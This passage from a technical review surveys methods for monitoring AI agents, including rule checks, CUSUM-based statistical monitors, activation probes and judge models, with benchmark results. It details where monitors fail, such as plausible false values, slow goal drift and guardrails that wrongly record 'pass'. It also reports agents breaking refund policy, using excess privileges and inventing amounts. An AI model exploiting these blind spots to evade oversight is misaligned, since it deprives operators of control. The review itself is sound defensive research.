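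A rule also fails if the trace doesn't record an event the rule depends on. Kekatos and colleagues applied general rules, such as requiring approval before a deletion or payment, to recorded runs that contained no approval events. The rules flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs because every risky action looked unapproved.

Other rules are sound but poorly suited to live alarms. Xiao and colleagues found that in 97% to 99% of its successful runs, Claude 3.7 broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. An operator who received an alarm for each violation would soon ignore them all. Violations of such a rule are better suited to a weekly report.

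Fixed checks are least effective at catching bad judgement. A program can confirm that an agent consulted three sources before recommending a supplier, but not that it weighed them sensibly. Nor can it confirm that an apology will satisfy the customer, though it can check that the order number is right. Open-ended tasks may have no required sequence of steps, no total and no list of acceptable answers to check against.

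Blocking can itself cause harm. If the refund agent paid each order separately, a check that stopped it after A and B would leave C unpaid, and if the agent were restarted carelessly, it might pay A and B twice. Elkoussy and Perez warn about such half-finished procedures but do not settle when to block, undo the work or call a person. The shop would need a record of completed payments to restart the run safely.

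None of the checks in this group can catch a wrong value that looks right. If the refund tool returns 55 for order C without an error, only a comparison with another source, such as the original sales record, would reveal that the shop owed 35.

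## Raising alarms from statistics of past runs

A statistical monitor learns from past runs and scores each new step, so it can raise alarms on faults that nobody wrote a rule for. But its scores don't show why a step was flagged, and some of the alarms will be false.

### Healthy runs or labelled runs

One kind of monitor learns only from healthy runs and raises an alarm when a new run looks unusual. It suits a new agent that hasn't failed often enough to provide examples of failure. Someone still has to confirm that the runs it learns from were healthy, and those runs have to come from the system the monitor will watch, with the same model, tools and settings. Dubey requires at least 15 such runs. But an unusual run isn't necessarily faulty. For example, the first customer to ask for a refund in another currency could set off an alarm.

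Another kind learns from runs labelled as successes or failures and raises an alarm when a new run resembles past failures. With enough examples, it can learn that foreign currencies are harmless. But it needs far more data, often thousands of runs with plenty of failures, and it may miss a fault unlike any in its training data. Each run needs only one label, which the refund shop could get by checking in its books whether the payment matched the amount due.

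### Measuring how surprising a step is

Dubey's monitor learns only from healthy runs. It describes each step with 43 numbers. Thirty-two come from cutting the text into three-character pieces and counting the pieces in 32 bins, so similar wording gives similar numbers. Four measure how uncertain the model was about the words it wrote. The other seven cover the type of action, the time it took, the length of the output and whether there was an error. Removing the four uncertainty numbers did not change the AUROC, so the method still works with a provider that withholds them. The monitor does need the tool results, because it can't react to corrupted data it never receives.

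The monitor then predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. It uses an echo-state network, a set of randomly connected units whose connections never change:

hₜ = (1 − α)hₜ₋₁ + α tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + Vxₜ)

Here xₜ holds the numbers that describe step t, and hₜ is the network's memory of the run up to that point. W and V are fixed random weights, and α sets how quickly the memory changes. Only the final layer, which predicts xₜ₊₁ from hₜ and xₜ, is trained. Fitting it to healthy runs takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a recurrent network with every connection trained.

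When the next step arrives, the monitor compares it with the prediction. It divides each error by the typical error for that number in healthy runs, squares the result and keeps the largest as the surprise. For example, the error flag is 0 for a successful call and 1 for a failed one. If the monitor predicts 0.1, the call fails and the typical error is 0.3, the result for that flag is ((1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.3)² = 9. The monitor averages the surprise over several random networks and converts it to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above the average for healthy runs.

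### Adding up the surprise with CUSUM

Healthy runs contain odd steps too, so an alarm at every surprising step would be wrong too often. Dubey's monitor uses CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total of the surprise:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The total starts at 0. Each step adds its z-score and subtracts a fixed allowance, k, and the total can never fall below 0. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. Here is the refund run with invented z-scores, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 4:

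| Step | What happens | z | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the orders | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | Reads A | 0.1 | 0 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | Reads B | −0.1 | 0 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | First error for C | 1.5 | 0 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | Second error for C | 2.0 | 1.0 + 2.0 − 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | Third error for C | 2.3 | 2.5 + 2.3 − 0.5 | 4.3, alarm |

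The alarm comes one step before the payment, early enough to stop the payment if the monitor runs in the harness. No single step was surprising enough to cross the threshold on its own. If order C had loaded on the second attempt and the next two steps had z-scores of 0, the total would have dropped from 1.0 to 0.5 and then to 0, with no alarm.

The allowance, k, determines the size of shift the monitor detects best. In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to catch. Among charts that go equally long between false alarms, this one detects a shift of that size fastest. The common choice of k = 0.5 therefore targets a shift of one standard deviation. With k = 1, the refund run would reach only 2.8 by step 6 and the payment would go through.

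A lower threshold raises the alarm sooner but also flags more healthy runs. With a threshold of 2, the alarm would come at step 5. With a threshold of 5, it couldn't come before the payment. Dubey takes the highest score from each of a set of healthy runs and picks a threshold that, for example, 95% of those scores stay below. The false-alarm rate in use can still be higher than this target implies. In one comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures but also flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs. A threshold set on one system can also fail completely on another.

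Kumar and colleagues also use CUSUM in their monitor for computer-use agents, and set its threshold using only successful runs. When they raised the allowed false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%, the monitor's recall rose from 41% to 56%, while the comparison method's recall rose only from 34% to 38%.

Dubey's monitor keeps separate totals for the text, the model's uncertainty and the action data, and uses the highest. A single average could hide a large change in the four uncertainty numbers among the other 39. In simulations, keeping separate totals mattered more than the choice of network. A fully trained recurrent network with the same separate totals did better than the echo-state network, so the echo-state network's main advantage is that it is quick to refit.

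### Which faults Dubey's monitor catches

Dubey tested the monitor on nine sets of real agent runs into which he had injected faults. Not every set contained every fault.

| Injected fault | Share detected, from the worst set to the best |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Sudden departure from the goal | 66–86% in four of the five sets that had it |
| Malformed tool result | 5–50% |
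| Wrong document returned | 0–20% |

The refund run is a favourable case because it has both of the faults at the top of the table. A slow departure from the goal is much harder to catch than a sudden one, because when each step differs only slightly from the one before, the network predicts it well and there is little surprise to add up.

The CUSUM monitor also needs enough steps after a fault for its running total to build up. Dubey compared it with a simpler method that scores each step separately by its distance from typical healthy steps. Across 1,002 runs with injected faults, the CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed the fault, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more. On two sets of short runs, the simpler method had the better AUROC.

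Many real failures leave little time to raise an alarm. Dubey also ran the monitor on 1,882 runs collected by another project, where 61% of the 771 failures ended within three steps of the fault. The monitor ranked the runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but at a 5% false-alarm setting it caught only 4.8% of the failures. It caught about half of the 53 failures that continued for nine or more steps after the fault.

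Combining the two methods helps when an operator doesn't know how long failures will take to develop. Of the 1,002 faulty runs, only the echo-state monitor detected 273, only the simpler one detected 57, and neither detected 300. A combined score had a slightly higher average AUROC than either method alone (0.826, against 0.802 and 0.807), but on seven of eight datasets it was no better than the better single method. It also needs labelled failures to set each method's weight.

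Injected faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. In 30 runs with no injected faults and a high randomness setting, the agents failed 11 times. The monitor caught one of the three failures in which an agent invented a count. Across all 11 failures, it distinguished failed runs from healthy ones no better than chance. Even after Dubey refitted it to runs with the same randomness setting, it flagged 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few for a firm estimate, but they give reason to doubt that a live system would match the rates in the table.

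### Why false statements are harder to catch

Dubey's monitor reacts to repeated calls, errors and unusual actions because these change the numbers it measures. A false statement can leave nearly all of those numbers unchanged. If the refund tool had returned 55 for order C when the shop owed 35, the call would still have succeeded, taken the usual time and returned a result of the usual length. The sentence "The amount for C is 55" also shares most of its three-character pieces with "The amount for C is 35".

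Dubey's monitor caught some types of failure much more often than others on ATBench, a collection of agent runs labelled safe or unsafe. It caught 50.8% of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it should have and 47.3% of those in which the agent relied on a tool's output without checking it, but only 3.8% of those with inaccurate information.

Extra measurements can reduce the gap when bad content also looks wrong. Dubey added nine, such as whether a tool result shares any words with the query and whether it starts as valid JSON, a common data format. They raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59% without reducing detection of other faults. For malformed JSON alone, detection reached 90%. These measurements can't help detect a wrong number in the right format, such as the 55.

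### Learning from runs that succeeded or failed

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, May 2026, revised September 2026) presents a monitor that learns from labelled runs. It first converts every step into a record with seven fields: metadata, observation, action, tool, arguments, result and status. Agents store their traces in different formats, so a language model reads twelve sample steps and proposes how to map them to these fields. A program then applies that mapping to every run, and the monitor makes no further model calls.

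The program turns the record of each step into 4,096 numbers, giving more weight to words that are frequent in that step but rare elsewhere. A small neural network sorts the steps into 16 or 32 unnamed types of event that it learns during training. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that updates a small memory after each step, estimates the risk of failure from the sequence of events.

The monitor always estimates that risk over a warning horizon, H. With H = 3, it estimates the chance that the run will end in failure within three more steps. Each step's training label is based on the run's length and final verdict. The refund run ends in failure at step 8, so with H = 3, only steps 5 to 8 are labeled "failing soon", even though the first error comes at step 4. With an unlimited horizon, all eight steps count as failing, including the harmless first one. A longer horizon therefore gives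 earlier warnings but noisier labels.

Huang and colleagues tested the monitor on runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (web browsing), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks with written guidance for the agent) and TerminalBench (command-line work). They used 70% of the runs for training and 10% each for setting thresholds, choosing the best version and the final test. They aimed for a 10% false-alarm rate. In this table, lead is the average share of a failed run that remained after the first alarm, with missed failures counted as zero.

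| Benchmark | Runs | Average steps | Recall, false alarms and lead with H = 3 | The same with no limit on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 6,047 | 9.3 | 51.4%, 7.4%, 3.5% | 65.7%, 9.1%, 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 10,832 | 15.5 | 99.7%, 12.3%, 16.5% | 87.8%, 10.8%, 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 10,951 | 32.4 | 74.1%, 9.0%, 5.9% | 69.6%, 10.1%, 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 34,397 | 36.9 | 96.4%, 9.5%, 22.4% | 87.9%, 10.9%, 62.3% |

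Averaged over all horizons, recall ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. The false-alarm rate sometimes missed its target, and on τ²-Bench it was above 10% at every horizon.

High recall is of little use if the alarms come too late. On WebArena with H = 3, the average lead was about a third of a step in a nine-step run, which leaves almost no time to act. Huang and colleagues also tested four older methods for finding anomalies in logs or predicting how a business process will end. One of them, based on counts of activities, caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but its alarms came with only 4% to 8% of the run left. Averaged over horizons, the older methods' lead was 3% to 12% of the run, compared with 15% to 39% for PrefixGuard.

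A version that averaged the text of all the steps so far, ignoring their order, ranked risk at least as well as the GRU in 15 of 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. The GRU's memory helped most when failure was close, improving the ranking score by about six percentage points on both WebArena and SkillsBench with H = 3.

The monitor also had an advantage in the test. Every task had appeared in the training set with other runs, so the monitor could have learned which tasks usually fail. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how well it works on new tasks or new agents.

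### The cost of a score

A monitor that calls no model can score every step with little delay. Dubey's monitor takes about 200 microseconds to score a step and typically another 674 to prepare the numbers. That is less than a millisecond per step, or about 7 milliseconds for the eight steps of the refund run. The agent's own model calls in that run take 1.1 to 1.9 seconds each. A judge model that took as long and checked every step would add more than a thousand times as much delay, plus the price of eight calls.

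Huang and colleagues don't report a time per step, but their GRU has a memory of only 16 or 32 numbers, and the computation per step doesn't grow with the length of the run. A judge model they tried for comparison had to be called at every step and ranked risk much less accurately. Training PrefixGuard took two to five minutes on three of the benchmarks and 45 minutes to two hours on TerminalBench.

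### A state machine learned from traces

A rising risk score doesn't show an operator what to look at, so Huang and colleagues extract a state machine from the same events. A program derives the states and transitions from past runs, whereas a person writes them for an ordering rule. The program first builds a tree of every event sequence in the training data. It then merges two points in the tree if a similar share of runs failed from each and the same next event leads to similar risks. The resulting machines averaged 5 to 32 states, depending on the benchmark and horizon, and kept about 91% of the GRU's ranking score.

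In one example, the task in two runs was to restore a phone customer's picture messages. The runs began the same way, then took different paths through the machine. The successful run changed the network mode from 2G and stayed in a low-risk state. The failed run reached a state with a 96.5% risk at step 13 of 20 and, after more attempted repairs, returned to it at step 19 with the phone still on 2G. An operator comparing the two paths could go straight to the steps where they separated.

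The state machine is better for explaining alarms than for raising them. On WebArena, it never raised one at the 10% setting. So many successful runs passed through its riskiest state that an alarm there would have exceeded the allowed rate of false alarms, and the machine had too few states to separate successful runs from failing ones more finely.

Huang and colleagues also combined a state machine with five rules for a retail agent, such as cancelling only pending orders and sending refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. They checked 359 runs and confirmed each violation in the original trace. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark scored as successes, 21 broke at least one rule, as did 19 of the 94 failures. In five of the 21, the shop's software never rejected a call, so the tools were laxer than the written policy.

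The rules account for most of this result, and a program could have applied them directly to the traces. Huang and colleagues had also written them after looking at failures in the same runs. But the result shows a weakness of learning from outcomes. If a benchmark scores a run as a success because the final database is correct, the monitor learns to treat everything the agent did as healthy, including a forbidden refund.

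### Probes on the model's activations

An operator who has the model's weights can also monitor its internal activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from them. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a run would fail from the activations at the end of each action. They tested three small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) in a text-based crafting game and a simulated web shop, and labelled 800 runs for each combination of model and environment.

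In the best case, the probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after the agent's first action, when there was almost no behaviour to judge. Ruan and colleagues then used probes at the first six steps to stop runs that looked likely to fail. In the crafting game, this saved 60.2% of the tokens and kept about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. When they required the method to keep 95% of those runs, probes saved 42.2% of the tokens, and a monitor that used only outside signals, such as error messages and output length, saved 24.8%. Adding those signals to the probe brought no further gain.

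Customers of a hosted model can't use this method because they have no access to the model's activations. The method also needs labelled runs, and Ruan and colleagues advise refitting the probes and thresholds when the tasks change.

### Whether the alarm concerns the run or the task

A probe with a high AUROC so early in a run may have detected that this particular attempt is going wrong, or only that the task is hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task by the same agent.

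They illustrate the problem with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a monitor ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9. Over all 20 runs, its AUROC is 0.90. Within either task, it is 0.5, because all ten attempts have the same score. Such a monitor could help the operator decide which task to give to a stronger model, but not which attempt to interrupt.

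The usual tests of monitors mostly measure this kind of knowledge. In the main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind an ordinary AUROC were between different tasks or different agents. When they compared attempts at the same task, most early signals nearly disappeared, and probes on two open-weight models had average AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513. This doesn't refute the earlier result from Ruan and colleagues, who used different models and tasks. They did test their probes on tasks absent from the training data, but a probe can detect that even a new task is hard.

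Dubey's monitor also did poorly on a collection of 67,074 coding runs. Its ordinary AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.55 for the first thirty steps and later reached 0.58 to 0.60, or 0.55 to 0.57 when comparing runs of the same task. Coding failures may look less unusual than the loops and tool errors Dubey injected. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues didn't test PrefixGuard, but PrefixGuard's test set repeated tasks from training, so some of its success, especially with an unlimited horizon, could come from having learned which tasks are hard. Kumar and colleagues' signals may also partly reflect task difficulty, since they already had an AUROC of 0.69 before the agent's first action.

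Run-specific signals became stronger as runs went on. In one collection of coding runs, the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The signals were weaker for better agents. Among 17 models on another benchmark, this AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Stronger models may make fewer of the obvious mistakes that these monitors detect. If so, the method will become less useful as agents improve.

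The usefulness of a weak signal depends on what an alarm triggers. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to find when abandoning a run early would be worthwhile. On their main collection, this required a monitor with a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, but real monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. Choosing which tasks to attempt, based on how often another model had solved them, worked much better.

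Abandoning a run because of a false alarm throws away work that might have succeeded. Calling for help does less harm. When Kumar and colleagues used alarms to bring in a stronger model, it stepped in on 38 runs and recovered 23 of 70 failures, and the average task score with this help was 86.8. For the refund agent, an alarm at step 6 could hold the next payment until a program recomputed the total or a person checked the amounts. A false alarm would then delay the customers' refunds a little.

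## Having a second model read the run

A judge model doesn't need a rule for each task or a record of past runs, and it can explain its verdict. In the medical scheduling case, it could detect that the agent cancelled the old appointment too early and describe the mistake in a sentence. But it is slower and more expensive than the other checks, and its verdicts are often wrong.

### What the judge reads and returns

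A judge for the refund agent needs the shop's request and each step's reasoning text, tool call and result. Without the results, it couldn't tell that the amount for order C never arrived. Its instructions describe the faults to look for and fix the format of the answer, so that a program can act on it. A verdict on step 7 could look like this:

```
fault: yes
step: 7
type: invented fact
quote: "probably 55"
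reason: No tool returned an amount for order C.
confidence: 0.9
```

The quote helps a person find the passage, and a program can check that those words really appear in the trace.

Telling a judge which kinds of fault to look for can greatly improve its accuracy. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models as judges of faulty chains of reasoning, with and without definitions of six kinds of fault. Gemini-3-Flash located the first faulty step in 92% of chains with the definitions and 59% without them. GPT-5.5 improved from 73% to 90%, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, already at 89% without them, gained only about a point.

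Long traces may not fit into the judge's context. In AgentChaosBench, a fault-finding test by Zhang and colleagues, the median trace had about 108,000 tokens and the longest about 638,000. They therefore also made a compact version of each trace, with one line per span that gives the span's name, status, duration, output size, number of identical calls and the first few words of its output. DeepSeek-v4-pro named the right fault in 24.8% of faulty traces with the compact version and 21.6% with the full one. Reading all 275 traces cost $1.91 with the compact version and $16.45 with the full one.

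But the compact version could cut off "probably 55". For the refund agent, it makes sense to shorten old steps but give the judge the full text of the step that requests a payment.

### How often to call the judge

A judge can read a run once, after it ends, or check it repeatedly while the agent works. Repeated checks take more compute because the judge rereads earlier steps. If a run has n steps of equal length and the judge reads the whole run so far after each step, it reads 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 steps. The table compares this schedule with schedules that use less compute.

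| When the judge reads, and how much | Steps read in an 8-step run | Steps read in a 100-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Once at the end, the whole run | 8 | 100 |
| After every step, the whole run so far | 36 | 5,050 |
| After every step, the last five steps | 30 | 490 |
| After every fifth step, the last eight steps | 5 | 157 |

The cheapest live schedule would fail on the refund run because the judge would read the run after step 5, when there had been only two errors, and not again until after the payment.

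In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the total tokens that agents and their monitors used on four benchmarks. With a judge that read the whole run so far before every action, the total was 2.44 times what the agent used alone. It was 1.54 times with their own system, Sentry, which looks at the last five steps, and 1.01 times with Wink, which follows the schedule in the table's last row.

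Frequent checks also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of healthy steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 15% of healthy eight-step runs (1 − 0.98⁸) and 52% of healthy 36-step runs. An operator will therefore experience a false-alarm rate per run that is much higher than the judge's rate per step.

The judge can check one step while the agent writes the next. This adds little delay and suits harmless steps such as reading the order data, but the harness still has to hold the payment until the judge has read step 7.

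### Stopping faulty reasoning mid-sentence

A monitor by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, which first appeared in March 2026, can interrupt a model while it is still reasoning. It splits the reasoning text at blank lines, or after 512 tokens if no blank line comes first. After each piece, the judge receives the original problem and all the pieces so far, and is told to assess only the newest. If the judge finds a fault, the monitor stops the model.

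The 92% comes from 600 faulty chains, some with natural mistakes and others with mistakes caused by attacks. Three doctoral students had marked the first faulty step in each. The best of the four existing methods tested, a model trained to score steps in mathematical solutions, located 74%. The new monitor raised false alarms on 2.1% of correct chains in one collection and 5.8% in another. These rates are for whole chains, so the calculation above doesn't apply to them.

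Stopping early can save a lot of time. One attack kept a small reasoning model in a loop for more than 428 seconds without the monitor and less than four seconds with it. On ordinary arithmetic questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 14% less time with the monitor, probably because the monitor cut some answers short. Its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 78.0% on those questions but fell from 85.0% to 82.3% on a general knowledge test.

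Wang and colleagues tested their monitor on reasoning problems, not on agents that use tools. The monitor needs the full reasoning text as the model writes it, so customers can't use it on hosted models that withhold that text.

One of the monitor's rules would also be risky for the refund agent. To avoid false alarms, the judge is instructed to flag only statements that the model presents as definite, not guesses or hypotheses. This is sensible for mathematics, where a model may need to try an idea before rejecting it, but the judge would likely not flag "probably 55". The error becomes definite when the agent requests a payment of 120, so a judge for agents has to read the tool call along with the reasoning.

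### Sentry

Sentry, which Ji and colleagues presented in October 2026, combines a judge with repairs. It first runs a fixed check on the format of the agent's next action and has the agent correct the format if it is wrong. The judge then reads the task, the proposed action and the last five rounds of reasoning, action and result. It looks for lack of progress, such as repeated actions, and for reasoning that the evidence doesn't support.

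When the judge finds a fault, Sentry gives the agent the diagnosis and up to five lessons from earlier repairs of similar faults. It then monitors the next ten rounds. If the agent seems to have recovered, Sentry stores a new lesson for later runs.

With Qwen3.5-9B as both agent and judge, the results improved on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Agent alone | With Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping), average reward | 0.170 | 0.468 |
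| AppWorld (tasks across several apps), checks passed | 25.6% | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair), issues resolved | 20% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay (recorded web tasks), share completed | 0.420 | 0.736 |

The judge accounts for only part of this improvement. The system also corrects badly formatted actions, which it can detect without a judge. The WebShop reward fell to 0.297 when Ji and colleagues switched off that correction, and to 0.272 when they kept it but switched off the repairs that depend on the judge.

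In a better test of the judge's repairs, the researchers continued the run from each of 200 points where the judge had found a fault, once with Sentry's advice and once without. The agent recovered from the fault in 60.5% of cases with the advice and 33.5% without it. The final score was better with the advice in 74 pairs, worse in 25 and the same in 101. Sentry's own judge decided whether the agent had recovered, so the final scores are stronger evidence.

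People also reviewed 200 short stretches of these runs and agreed with Sentry's decision on whether to step in 86% of the time. That figure combines missed faults with unnecessary interruptions, so we can't get the recall or the false-alarm rate from it. Unnecessary interruptions can make the agent perform worse. When Sentry gave advice at every scheduled check, whether or not the judge had found a fault, the WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below what the agent scored alone.

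Five steps was a good amount for the judge to read on WebShop. The reward was 0.352 when it saw one step and 0.384 when it saw 15. In the refund run, a judge checking the payment at step 7 would see steps 2 to 6, which include both known amounts and all three errors. If the shop had asked about 20 orders, the judge would no longer see the first amounts and couldn't check the total, but a fixed check that stores every amount would still work.

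Sentry added 46 seconds of running time per task on Mind2Web Replay but saved 46 seconds per task on AppWorld, perhaps because agents there spent less time stuck.

### Naming the fault in a trace

AgentChaosBench, published in August 2026, tests whether a model can diagnose faults in an agent's tools and connections. Zhang and colleagues took five applications, including a database assistant and a recruitment assistant, in which three to five agents share the work. They ran each application on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten injected faults. That gave 250 faulty traces and 25 healthy ones. They removed all signs of the injection and asked models to rank the possible faults, with "no fault" as an eleventh option.

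Four small Qwen models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, ranked the correct fault first in 13.6% to 19.2% of the faulty traces. Random guessing would score about 9%. DeepSeek-v4-pro, a much stronger model, reached 24.8%. It correctly named the component at fault in 31% of cases and got both the fault and the component right in 22%.

The average hides large differences between faults. This table shows how often the right answer was among a model's first three guesses, out of 25 traces for each fault:

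| Injected fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 25 | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | 20 | 23 |
| Another agent replies slowly | 13 | 7 |
| Tool responds slowly | 9 | 11 |
| Same call repeated at least three times | 6 | 2 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | 5 | 3 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | 3 | 10 |
| Tool output contains wrong content | 5 | 4 |
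| Oversized response fills the model's context | 1 | 0 |
| Guardrail lets a forbidden request through | 1 | 1 |

The most surprising failure was missing repeated calls. The compact trace gave the number of identical calls on each line, yet DeepSeek-v4-pro listed repetition among its guesses in only 2 of 25 cases. Zhang and colleagues had checked that each trace contained at least three identical calls, so a simple counter would have caught all 25. Using a judge model for checks like this is wasteful.

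The bypassed guardrail is a more worrying failure because no simple program can replace the judge in detecting it. A guardrail is a check that should block forbidden requests. In these traces, it recorded "pass" for a request it should have blocked, and the models usually reported no fault. To find the fault, a judge would have to know the policy and check the request against it.

These scores measure diagnosis, which is harder than raising an alarm. A model that reported a slow tool when the real fault was a corrupted result would be marked wrong, but its report would still have led an operator to look at the run. On the healthy traces, Qwen3-14B raised one false alarm in 25 and DeepSeek-v4-pro raised three.

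A single verdict from DeepSeek-v4-pro is also less reliable than its average accuracy suggests. Zhang and colleagues ran it twice on the same traces, with its randomness set to zero both times. Its first choice changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy stayed within a point. An operator who bases a serious decision on a judge model should probably run it more than once.

### Adding a healthy run for comparison

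Zhang and colleagues also gave three of the Qwen models a fault-free run of the same request to compare with the faulty one. The models then included the right fault in their first three guesses more often, by 3.9 percentage points for the smallest model and 10.7 for the largest.

The gain came from faults that are easy to spot by comparing the run with a healthy one. For Qwen3-14B, detection of oversized responses rose by 55 points and detection of slow tools by 35. The comparison didn't help with bypassed guardrails, because the guardrail recorded "pass" in both runs. Detection of wrong tool output fell by 5 to 15 points. Two outputs can differ for harmless reasons, and the models failed to distinguish those differences from errors.

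A live monitor will rarely have a healthy run of exactly the same request. The refund shop could supply a similar run from the day before, in which the agent read each order once and then paid. Comparing the two runs would make the three calls for order C stand out, but it couldn't show that the shop owed 35 for the order.

### Finding the step where the run went wrong

A developer repairing an agent needs to know which step caused the failure. Who&When, an influential test from 2025, contains failed runs from both automatically generated and hand-built teams of agents. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the test's two scores. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge names the exact faulty step. Agent accuracy requires only the right agent, so it is easier to achieve than step accuracy when each agent takes many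 steps.

Dubey cites 2025 results of 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% in identifying the faulty step. TRAIL, another 2025 test, also required models to locate problems in agents' traces.

Later methods do better by dividing the search into stages. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model describe how the task should be solved, without showing it the intermediate steps. This keeps the model from adopting the agent's mistaken assumptions. The method then looks for steps that depart from the description and works out which errors were carried over from earlier steps. Finally, it assesses, for up to three candidate steps, whether correcting that step would have led to the right answer. In the refund run, the method should trace the wrong total of 120 in the final report back to the guess at step 7.

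FALAT found the right step in 46.0% of the automatically generated runs and 29.1% of the hand-built ones, compared with 37.3% and 17.0% for an earlier method using the same underlying models. In October, *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported beating the strongest method in its comparison by 5.7 and 9.2 points on the two parts of Who&When. Its system examines a model's internal activations while the model reads the failed run, rather than asking for a written verdict.

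Both methods start from a complete run that is known to have failed. A live judge has only the steps so far, not the outcome. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a small judge of the same name that works under these conditions. After each step, the judge either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and names the faulty step and agent. Its training used pairs of partial runs that were identical except that one also included the faulty step, so the judge had to learn where a run goes wrong.

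On held-out runs from the same collection as its training data, AgentForesight identified the right step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 2.4% of healthy ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the right step nearly as often (54.0%) but raised false alarms on 43.2% of healthy runs. Training seems to have helped the small model mainly by reducing false alarms.

AgentForesight's step accuracy on Who&When was 57.7%, but this isn't comparable with the 14.2% from 2025. The new score seems to count only runs in which the judge raised an alarm, so missed failures wouldn't lower it. The judges' percentages are consistent with different totals, such as 15 of 26 runs for AgentForesight and 3 of 43 for Gemma3-4B.

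### How injected faults give themselves away

Some judges may score well because the test runs contain accidental clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a set of 311 runs into which researchers had injected a fault. Because of how the researchers had resumed the runs, the agent's reasoning text nearly always stopped after the faulty step. Choosing the last step with any reasoning text therefore identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which had no training on these runs, scored 58.8%.

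Xu and Gao then trained small judges on runs of this kind, and the judges scored at least 99.7%. When plausible reasoning was added after the fault, the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 lost only 4. The trained judges had evidently learned to detect where the reasoning stopped, which is useless on a real run.

Xu and Gao found a related problem in the collection behind AgentForesight, which mixes injected faults with natural ones. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the current step found 50.3% of failures, the same share as GPT-4.1. But the classifier found 65.7% of the injected faults and only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The tie is misleading because natural faults are the ones an operator has to catch. Xu and Gao didn't test AgentForesight itself, but it was trained on the same collection and could have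 learned similar clues.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every judge with rules that don't use the steps' content, such as always choosing the first, middle or last step. The useful figure is the judge's accuracy minus that of the best such rule. If most faults in a test occur at the last step, even a highly accurate judge may do little better than always choosing that step.

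### Combining a judge with a statistical monitor

Dubey tested a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, on 161 prompts made from labelled runs. Its recall was 0.548 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.65), and its false-alarm rate was 0.052. He had planned around a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, so an operator shouldn't assume such figures without measuring them.

The judge and Dubey's statistical monitor missed different faults. The judge caught every departure from the goal but only 18% of the runs with corrupted content. The monitor caught all of the corrupted content in the same set of runs, though it did much worse on corrupted content in other sets. The difference makes sense because a judge can compare an agent's actions with the user's request, but corrupted text may still look plausible to it.

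The operator can combine the monitor and the judge by acting when either raises an alarm, or only when both do. The table applies Dubey's figures for the judge to the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 50 of them faulty, with a monitor that has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It assumes that their mistakes are independent.

| Act on an alarm from | Faulty runs caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
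|---|---|---|
| The monitor alone | 30 | 95 |
| The judge alone | 27 | 49 |
| Either one | 41 | 139 |
| Both | 16 | 5 |

If the two miss different faults, as Dubey found, acting when either raises an alarm will catch more than 41 faulty runs, and acting only when both do will catch fewer than 16.

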